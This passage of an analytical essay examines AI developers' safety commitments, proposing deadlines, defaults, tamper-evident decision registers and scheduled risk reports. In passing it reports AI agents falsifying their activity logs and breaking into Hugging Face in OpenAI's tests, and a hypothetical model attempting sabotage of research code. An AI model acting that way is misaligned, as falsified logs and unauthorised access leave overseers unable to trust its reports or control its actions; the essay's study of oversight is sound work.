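| Evidence | Within five working days of the ruling, or of a missed deadline, the company publishes the dates, the decider's name, the outcome and a summary of the reasons. An outside auditor sees the full report. |
| Changes | The company publishes old and new wording side by side 30 days before a change takes effect. The old wording still governs any model that has already met the trigger. A new interpretation counts as a change. |

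A commitment to "require safeguards" describes a state of affairs, as does a requirement to keep Utah's wilderness unspoiled. A report and a ruling on it are discrete acts, so a reader can ask whether they exist.

The trigger has to be an event that the company cannot miss or dispute. Google had promised new safety evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account from the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch.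 Most people would call the increase in score material, but Google had kept the right to decide what "material" meant.

A breach is harder to dispute when a commitment sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see the conflict, and xAI had to explain it, saying that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. One more sentence in the rule, stating which models it covered, would have removed that excuse.

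OpenAI's table shows how wording can seem concrete but leave room for argument. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal. Johnston thought that the Hugging Face agents met the definition on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that nobody could tell whether their exploits covered every level of severity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

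If OpenAI wanted to keep its narrower reading, the redraft could require the report only for models that complete at least half of a named set of day-long tasks without help. The redraft would then also need a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating every model as autonomous until the company has run the test. Outsiders could tell if OpenAI breached either version.

The default determines who benefits from delay. If a company lets its staff keep using a model until somebody objects, postponing the review has the same effect as approving the model. Under the redraft, postponing the review keeps use small, so the people who want to use the model have a reason to press for a ruling. The deadline is still useful because it lets outsiders know when to expect an answer.

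If the Safety Advisory Group had recorded its finding on 20 January, the ruling would have been due on 3 February and its publication by 10 February, the day Fortune ran its story. Fortune's reporter would then have had either a decision to examine or a missed deadline to write about.

The rule on interpretations responds to how OpenAI defended one of its models. The company explained what its commitment was intended to mean in a note in the system card, which was published with the model. The drafters may well have meant that from the start, but a company is hardly bound by a promise if it can wait until the promise falls due to say what it means.

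### When the default is a halt

OpenAI's framework already contains one strong default. If a model is Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model, it paused only those internal activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. In February, "cannot rule out" had been enough for the company to treat a model as High.

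On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company believed its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding and the dates, and for disclosing that it had held work back. But an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether a full halt was required or, if so, on which day it should have begun. That depends on when a model "reaches" a level and when a safeguard counts as "specified", and OpenAI decided both itself.

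Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable default. The company would pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the policy's third version, in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable rulings under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

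Gallagher quotes a 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher also objects to a second document, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. That document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the detailed promises are in a policy that the law does not enforce. Yet Gallagher largely accepts the company's diagnosis, writing that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Gallagher proposes that a body outside the companies write the standards for all of them, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounts.

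Karnofsky's point can be put as arithmetic. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when a pause would cost less than the expected loss from bending a ruling to avoid it, which is the amount it would lose if outsiders found out times the chance that they do. If a pause would cost $500 million and exposure would cost $1 billion, the company keeps its promise only if the chance of exposure is above one half. For a private judgement about what a model can do, the chance is probably much lower.

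People at these companies care about more than money, and if Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's staff resisted the temptation. Still, the calculation suggests two changes. Publishing the evidence behind each ruling raises q. A milder default, such as limiting internal use, lowers C and gives the company less reason to fudge the ruling, but it protects people less than a pause would if the danger is real.

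Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so critics could argue about the new wording, whereas OpenAI's critics had no such opportunity before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. A notice period, with the old rule still binding on models that had already met its trigger, would have added some protection against a company dropping a promise just as it becomes difficult to keep.

### The White House accord

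On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Its four points covered internal controls on models, staff with enough power to oversee them, independent audits, and review by a committee of each company's board (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

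The accord had no deadlines, so a signatory that had done nothing by the end of November had not broken it. That changed on 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, all still voluntary.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
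|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, since a company could rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company can name one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it appears, and whether it has dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
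| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance | Nothing, since a company can aim and miss |

The dates are an improvement. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and refusing to answer will look bad, which it would not have in November. The roadmap may be the most useful item, because a company that publishes a timeline gives outsiders new dates to hold it to.

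However, the companies promised only to hire auditors. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and wait years for a report without breaking its word. The published commitments also do not define an auditor's task, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to take in embedded evaluators, might argue that they have met this commitment. A better version would require the auditor to give the board committee a signed opinion on named controls by 30 June 2027, and the company to publish the conclusion, or disclose that none had arrived, within ten working days.

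Even then, someone would have to act on an unfavorable opinion. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, argues that outside evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" unless fixing deficiencies is mandatory and everyone's responsibilities are clear. The signatories have not promised to fix deficiencies or to make clear who is responsible for what.

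### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

In a predecessor to the 2026 accord, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, on such matters as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Researchers later turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company based on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, scored at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher.

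Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights well and said nothing, perhaps for security reasons. The White House had not required companies to show how they were keeping their promises, so a low score could mean either bad conduct or a lack of disclosure. High scores also need careful interpretation, because large companies have more staff to write disclosures, and early signatories may have been the ones already doing the work.

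Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or stated the level of capability at which they would stop development. The study assessed only the documents, so a company with a low score may still behave well, but readers of its framework would struggle to tell if it were behaving badly.

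Both exercises depend on what companies choose to write down. Andrew King and Michael Lenox had better data when they studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), because the law made factories report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined. Members did not improve faster than other firms and, if anything, improved more slowly. At that time the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties. One programme in a different industry cannot settle whether voluntary promises work. But without the emissions data, researchers might have had only the members' own accounts.

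### Whether precise promises age badly

A developer could reasonably object that precise commitments go out of date quickly in this field. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. A threshold tied to the old test would no longer have distinguished between models. OpenAI's own framework has also dated in places. It defines one level of AI self-improvement by comparison with what the company's researchers could do in 2024, and that baseline becomes harder to apply as the people and their tools change. The policy writer Dean Ball makes a related point about SB 53, that the law is arguably stronger because it leaves technical standards open while the technology changes so quickly.

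A public procedure for changing the text answers most of this objection. A company that wants to replace an outdated test can give notice, explain why, and run the old and new tests once on the same model so that readers can compare the results. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a rule, it can change the rule at once, publish its reasons within two days, and let the emergency version lapse after 60 days unless that version goes through the ordinary procedure.

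The procedure is a weaker answer to the worry that precision deters companies from promising anything. That worry seems real, since Anthropic put its thinner commitments in its second document, the one the law would enforce. Companies may be less afraid to make a promise if they know how they can get out of it, but this also makes the promise easier to abandon. The rule that old wording still governs models that have already met the trigger is meant to balance these effects. It lets a company exempt future models from a promise that has turned out badly, but not a model that has already met the trigger when the promise becomes inconvenient.

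A precise limit also gives companies a reason to aim just under it. After xAI set its limit of 50% on the MASK benchmark, it released a model that scored 49%. One such score doesn't prove that the company aimed for it, and the limit is meant to make companies train their models to lie less. But if several models in a row scored just below the limit, outsiders would have reason to ask for a new test that the company had not seen.

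The objection applies mainly to capability thresholds, which go out of date because they describe the technology. A deadline, a named decider, a default and a duty to publish do not depend on what models can do, so a company could have written them in 2023 much as it would today. A developer that cannot say what level of hacking ability is too dangerous can still promise that a named person will rule on the question by 31 March, that the model will stay in limited use until then, and that the company will publish the ruling within a week. Outsiders might disagree with the ruling and have no firm standard to judge it by, but on 8 April they would know whether anyone had made it.

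## Recording decisions when they are made

A company that promises a decision by 31 March gives outsiders a date to check. If they later want to know who made the decision, what that person had seen and who objected, they need a record made at the time, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to give neater reasons for it than they really had. AI developers have little guidance on keeping such a record. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their survey of open problems in AI risk management to keep its scope manageable.

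Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write an entry in a decision register before it acts on a decision. The entry would name the decider and the people who provided the evidence, set out any objections raised in advance, and note whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would also list any warning the decider overrode. Staff would record the outcome later.

The register would include decisions made well before a release. Staff would record which training environments they filtered out, which tests they ran and which incidents they classed as minor. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a choice on 27 June, when they let the hacking tests continue after an alert. A short note written that evening would have shown what they knew at the time.

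### What goes into an entry

Developers make too many choices to record them all. In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), independent researcher Amadeus Brandes argues that a decision needs a record only if neither observation nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would have settled it. For example, if the threshold is 20 solved tasks and a model solves three, an ordinary test log is enough. Developers should probably make one exception and record every departure from a commitment, however obvious the reason seemed, because the person who finds it obvious may be wrong.

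Brandes derives ten questions from four things a reader may want to do with a record: explain the decision, see how far it extends, work through it again and challenge it. Some of the questions go beyond the list of Rosenbacke and colleagues. An entry should state which rule the decider applied and how, what must stay true for the decision to hold, and where to send a challenge. It should also state what the decision does not establish, which is valuable in AI because a reader can easily take "threshold not reached" to mean "safe".

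Some entries will contain secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor read everything and give the public a summary. The company could withhold details from the summary if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide the entry's existence. An entry about an unpatched security flaw might appear in public as a number, a date, an owner and the words "withheld for 90 days". The supervisor would also keep the names of people who objected confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

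Even a bare list reveals some information. If a dozen entries labelled "biology" appeared in one week, rivals and journalists would draw conclusions. The company could leave out the subject and publish only each entry's number and date, and outsiders would still know that there was a decision to ask about.

### Two specimen entries

The names and numbers in these entries are invented. The second entry covers the postponed sabotage test, this time with a record.

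| Field | Entry 214: threshold not reached | Entry 231: test postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Ruling 3 March, 16:10. Entry written 17:25. | Decision 9 April, 11:00. Entry written 11:20. |
| Question | Has checkpoint 9 reached the High threshold for hacking? | Can the sabotage test of the internal research model wait? |
| Standard | High means solving at least 20 of 40 named day-long tasks without help. | Staff run the test every 90 days. They last ran it on 15 January, so it is due on 15 April. |
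| Evidence | The model solved 14 tasks and failed 21. Five crashed. Full logs attached. | In January the model attempted sabotage in 2 of 1,000 trials. Its share of new research code has since risen from 20% to 60%. |
| Challenge beforehand | Entry 211, 2 March: a tester objects that the model had one attempt per task, while an attacker could make many. | Entry 229, 8 April: an engineer objects that the January result predates the heavier use. |
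| Answer | Accepted. Testers will rerun all 40 tasks with ten attempts each. | Accepted in part. Until the test, a person reviews every change the model makes to security code. |
| Decider | Maria Lindqvist, head of safety | Daniel Osei, research operations manager |
| Decision and reason | Not reached. Even if all five crashed tasks had succeeded, the total would be 19. | Postponed. The three people who run the test are busy with a launch until 24 April. |
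| Does not establish | That later checkpoints are below the threshold, or that the model is safe to release | That the model is still as reliable as in January |
| Reversible? | Yes. Staff can withdraw the model within an hour, and no copy has left the company. | The delay is. Damage from sabotaged code may not be. |
| Lapses | 17 March, or when staff start using a new checkpoint, if sooner | 29 April, 17:00. If there is no result by then, the model stops writing research code. Only the head of safety can renew, once, in a new entry. |
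| Follow-up | New entry with the rerun results by 17 March | New entry with the test result by 29 April |

Entry 214 shows how close the ruling was. The model could have come within one task of the threshold, and the tester had a good argument that the count was too low. Lindqvist's ruling may still have been right, since the company had set its threshold for a single attempt, but an auditor would know to ask for the rerun.

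The lapse date is the most important part of entry 231. When the manager in the original story put the test off without writing anything down, forgetting about it prolonged the delay. With the lapse date, if everyone forgets, the model stops writing research code on 29 April and people start asking why. The company should enforce the date through its access software, because a busy team may forget it.

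Nobody edits an entry after filing it. The outcome goes into a new entry that cites the original entry's number, so a later reader can distinguish what the decision-maker knew at the time from what the company learned afterwards.

Instructions to AI agents need entries too, since an agent may act on one decision for months. Besides the expiry date, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the owner write a one-line statement of the agent's purpose and grant only the permissions it needs. A separate monitoring system would log what the agent does. The agents in OpenAI's July tests falsified their activity logs, so an agent's own record of what it did is poor evidence.

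### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish two numbers for every new generation of model. Time to build is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review. The reviewers fix the contents of the review before they begin, and it covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

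Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 40 days and one team needs 60 days to review each. The second review starts 20 days late, because the team is still working on the first, and ends 80 days after its model is ready. The fifth ends 140 days after its model is ready, and by then the developer has finished three more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog of unanswered questions "review debt".

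They do not treat any ratio between the two numbers as dangerous in itself, since a good review need not take less time than training. Instead, the developer would publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before the next big step, such as certain tests or the review of serious incidents. The clocks would then show how much pressure that rule is under.

A company can easily manipulate both clocks, by starting the first one late or by defining the review so narrowly that it ends early. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep the clocks. Until one exists, they ask the company to publish its definitions with the numbers. Two other problems are harder to fix. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, so the starting date is partly a matter of choice. And as AI does more of the checking, the second number may fall even if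 nobody understands the models better.

A third interval, the time between the first sign of a problem and a proper assessment of it, may be more useful than the other two. At OpenAI it was about two months, from the unauthorised traffic in May to the audit in July. A company with a register could calculate this interval for every incident from the dates of its entries.

### Proving that nobody wrote an entry later

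A company can prove that an entry existed on a certain day without letting anyone read it. It needs a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to work back from the string to the file, or how to make two files that share a string. For entry 214 the procedure would go like this:

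1. Lindqvist finishes the entry and saves the exact file.
2. Software draws a long random number, called a salt, and attaches it to the file.
3. The software hashes the two together. The company publishes the resulting string that day in a place it cannot alter, such as a newspaper or an auditor's website.
4. The company keeps the entry and the salt secret, and deposits a sealed copy of both with the auditor.
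5. When someone questions the ruling, the company hands over the entry and the salt. The checker repeats the calculation and compares the strings.

If the strings match, the entry existed in exactly that form on the day of publication. The salt prevents outsiders from guessing the entry. Without it, if they know the company's form and can narrow an entry down to two possible rulings, 30 dates and 20 deciders, a laptop could hash all 1,200 possible entries in a moment to find the match. A salt of 128 random bits multiplies the possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸, so a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

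Anthropic has already used hashes in this way. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described unfixed software flaws that the company's model had found. Carlini and colleagues couldn't publish the details safely, so they published 15 hashes of the reports and attack programs. They mention no salt, and hardly needed one, because nobody could guess a long technical report word for word. They concede that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty".

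A hash also gives only the latest date on which the entry could have been written. A manager could make a decision on 1 March, write flattering reasons on 20 March and publish the hash that evening. The times inside the entry do not help because, as Brandes points out, a timestamp is a statement like any other. Brandes's software flags a record dated more than 24 hours after the decision, but it relies on the dates the writer supplied. To catch the manager, someone would have to compare the entry with emails or server logs.

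A company could cheat more easily by writing two memos before a difficult ruling, one concluding that the model has reached the threshold and the other that it has not. It could publish both hashes, wait to see how things turn out, and reveal only the memo that suits it. Anyone who checked that memo against its hash would correctly find it genuine and old. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by promising to reveal the document behind every hash they listed within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

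A register can close the loophole by giving every entry the next number in a single sequence. The company then has to account for every number. If entries 214 and 215 contradict each other, an auditor who opens one will open the other as well. The company can lock the sequence with an append-only log, to which people can add but from which they cannot remove anything unnoticed. Write Cₙ for the salted hash of entry n and H for the hash function. The link for that entry is

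Lₙ = H(n, Cₙ, Lₙ₋₁)

Each link includes the one before it, so the latest link depends on every entry so far. Suppose that in June somebody rewrites entry 214. The entry's hash changes, which changes link 214 and every link after it. The new links no longer match the ones the company published in March, April and May. Deleting or inserting an entry would have the same effect.

An auditor can recheck a chain of a few thousand decisions in under a second. A log of everything a company's agents do would be far longer, so a tree suits it better. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. To prove that an entry is among a million, the company supplies about 20 strings, one for each level of the tree. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for AI agents, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof takes only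 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, which publicly records websites' security certificates, works on the same principle. Its users can also check that today's log begins with an unaltered copy of yesterday's.

None of this works if the company keeps the only copy of the links, because it could then recalculate the whole chain. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes this limit in its own tool for logging AI decisions, which it describes as local evidence that falls short of a transparency system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests keeping a signed log inside the organisation and lodging the latest link outside it at intervals, so the company doesn't need a public blockchain. The intervals should be short, because a company that lodges a link once a month can rewrite up to a month of entries.

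A company might also keep two registers and show a different one to each reader. Readers can catch this by comparing the latest link each was shown. The auditor holds a sealed copy in case the company claims to have lost an awkward entry. The chain can't reveal decisions that nobody entered, so an auditor has to look for those by other means.

### How registers fail

A company can log real dissent too late to matter. A reader should be suspicious if objections are logged at the same time as the decisions they challenge, or appear mainly after something has gone wrong. In the specimen register, the objection has its own number, 211, and the chain proves that it came before the ruling. American courts are also wary of reasons given late. In 2020 the Supreme Court repeated that judges should review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and called grounds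 offered later "post hoc rationalization".

Researchers who run clinical trials are supposed to register beforehand which outcome they will measure. The COMPare project, which Brandes cites, checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58. Registration did not stop researchers from changing their outcomes, but the project could count the changes only because it could compare the papers with the registered outcomes.

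A register entry that lists a committee as the decider hides who made the decision. For years General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the problem had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". A register is developing the same problem when its decider field names a group, or when nobody can say whom to interview about a decision.

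At General Motors, the engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved a change to the ignition switch without giving the new part a new number. Fortune (2014) quotes the inquiry's finding that this held investigators back for years. DeGiorgio denied doing anything wrong and said he didn't remember authorising the change. An AI developer can make the same mistake by altering a test, a monitor or a threshold and keeping its old name, so every entry in the decision record should cite exact versions.

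Staff can also make the real decision in a channel that keeps no record. Google's internal chat program deleted messages after 24 hours unless employees turned history on. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in one antitrust case that Google had let this continue for nearly four years while under investigation. In a separate case, brought by the game maker Epic and others, Google said that it had taken reasonable steps and that the law did not demand perfection. It also said, according to *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, that the plaintiffs had not explained why chats would contain anything missing from its huge store of emails and documents.

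Judge James Donato, who heard the Epic case, disagreed. In March 2023 he found that Google had left employees to decide for themselves which chats to keep, and had intended to keep the lost chats out of the litigation. He later told the jury about the deleted messages. He called his instruction "permissive", meaning that jurors could assume the messages were unfavourable to Google but did not have to, although Legal Dive relayed a report that he had told them to assume this. The jury found for Epic on every count in under four hours, though nobody can say how much the deleted chats contributed to the verdict.

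Two other federal judges criticised Google without punishing it. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes Judge Amit Mehta as "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence might well deserve a penalty. A company deciding whether to keep records would notice that only one of the three judges imposed a consequence for the missing chats.

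An auditor can look for discussions that stop just before the decision, entries that cite a meeting with no notes, and chat settings that delete messages sooner than the register's rules allow. People settle difficult questions better by talking, so the company shouldn't ban calls, but it can require an entry before anyone acts on a decision. If the software that starts a training run or widens access to a model requires an entry number, people can decide wherever they like but have to write the decision down before it takes effect.

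A register of decisions can fail simply because nobody reads it or because its entries contain too little. Brandes tested a format for decision records and found that the software accepted a record with the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge all left blank. Real records can be nearly as empty. European law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or restrict an account. Brandes took 25 such statements from 25 platforms, and 18 did not explain in writing why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding.

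Hospitals have learned a similar lesson from checklists. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Alex Haynes and colleagues, reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Ontario then required one across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals there, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. Critics of the study suspected that many teams had ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

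Readers can tell that a register has become a formality when its entries repeat the same phrases, review dates pass without a new entry, and objections never change a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. They prefer it to a count of stopped projects because frequent stops may mean either alert reviewers or careless earlier work.

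### Slower work, lawsuits and candour

Developers will object that this takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges sign for their decisions and that "none of them is slower for it". They give no data, and three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions. Evidence from medicine suggests that they are too optimistic. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues followed 57 American doctors, who spent 49% of their working time on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients.

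Much of that burden comes from recording every routine visit, often for billing. A register limited to unsettled decisions and broken commitments would be far smaller. If a developer made 300 entries for a model and each took half an hour, the total would be 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. This is a rough guess, but even five times as much work would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Delay is a more serious problem than labour, because the person making a decision may have to wait for an objection and then answer it. In an emergency, staff should act first and write the entry within a day.

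The legal objection is harder to answer. An entry showing that a named manager overrode a warning is useful evidence for a plaintiff. Business Standard reports that some General Motors employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The company still paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over the ignition switch, but that shows only that avoiding notes may fail to protect a company. Other companies may have avoided notes and never been caught.

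Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a good record also protects people by showing that a decision that turned out badly was reasonable at the time. Some evidence suggests that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to Allen Kachalia and colleagues in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the offers of money may have mattered more than the honesty. A developer that expects a few enormous lawsuits might reasonably remain worried.

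Finally, people may speak less freely when someone is writing down what they say. Chappidi and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in various industries. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded it. One described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. An append-only log would expose these alterations, but it would not help the colleagues whom respondents described as depressed or less focused.

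The Federal Reserve provides a better test of candour. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they found that members came better prepared. They judged that this benefit outweighed the loss.

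A decision register doesn't have to be a transcript. It only has to record the final objection and the answer to it, so staff can argue as loosely as they like beforehand. Staff who object could be protected much as American pilots are when they report mistakes. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976. An AI developer could let staff file objections under a pseudonym that only the outside auditor can trace. The person who makes the decision should not get this protection, because whoever has the power to go ahead has to explain the choice.

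## Publishing on a schedule instead of only at release

An auditor can read a decision register, but everyone else depends on what the company publishes and when. Developers publish most of their safety information when they release a model. The company that put off its sabotage test had no launch planned, so it would have had no occasion to publish anything about the test. If it had reported every three months and given the date of each safety test, readers of its July report would have seen that the latest sabotage test was six months old.

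Reports tied to a release and reports tied to the calendar bring different decisions to light:

| Decision | Report at release | Report every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Same day | Some months later |
| Use a model internally before its release | Only once the model ships | Yes |
| Keep a model for internal use only | Never | Yes |
| Postpone a test between launches | Only if the result is still missing at the next launch | Yes, if the report gives test dates |
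| Switch off a safeguard on a released model | Only if the change counts as a new version | Yes, if the report covers safeguards |
| Start and end a risky use between two reports | No | Only if the report covers the whole period and not just its last day |

Release reports have an advantage that the table doesn't show. If a report has to come out before a launch, staff will finish it because the company wants the launch to go ahead. Periodic reports lack this pressure because nobody inside the company is waiting for them.

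Periodic reports are also slow. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to a month before publication. With that lag, a decision made just before the cutoff becomes public after a month, but one made just after it doesn't become public until the next report. The average delay is two and a half months for quarterly reports and four months for six-monthly ones. OpenAI's agents went from their first message board to the break-in at Hugging Face in only about two months, so a quarterly report could easily have come out too late to warn of it.

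### What a system card covers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers the training data, the use of crowd workers, testing by outsiders, and the evaluations required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also compares the model with earlier ones on tasks from software engineering to life-sciences research. This is a fairly full account of the evidence behind one decision, the decision to release the model.

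A card published at release is less useful for judging what happened earlier. Anthropic deploys its frontier models inside the company before releasing them, so some of the risk arises before the card is published. A card about one model also has no obvious place to report on the security of the company's other models, or on a model that will never be released.

### Anthropic's reports of February and August 2026

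Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the third version of its policy. Anthropic says the report differs from a system card in covering models that only staff use, examining safeguards as well as what the models can do, and giving an overall rating for each of four dangers. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic left the review of its own decisions for later reports because there was no earlier report to look back on.

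The second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it at 186 pages, almost all new. The report disclosed two unreleased models and several mistakes unrelated to a launch, such as agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be worth much, and wrote that he had been wrong.

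The most serious late disclosure concerned Anthropic's biological safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the problem without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic reviewed them, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

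The gap was about nine months old when the February report came out. The report missed it because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August the company disclosed the gap and revised its rating of the biological risk as of February from very low to low. It also wrote that it now considered other, similar problems more likely.

A schedule doesn't help a company find what it isn't looking for. But the February rating was a dated public claim, and Anthropic had to write another report six months later, in which it could either correct the claim or knowingly leave it uncorrected. A release would have been a poor trigger for reporting here. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, but the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Access for contractors who rate answers for training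 seems to fall within that exception, however many contractors there are.

### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

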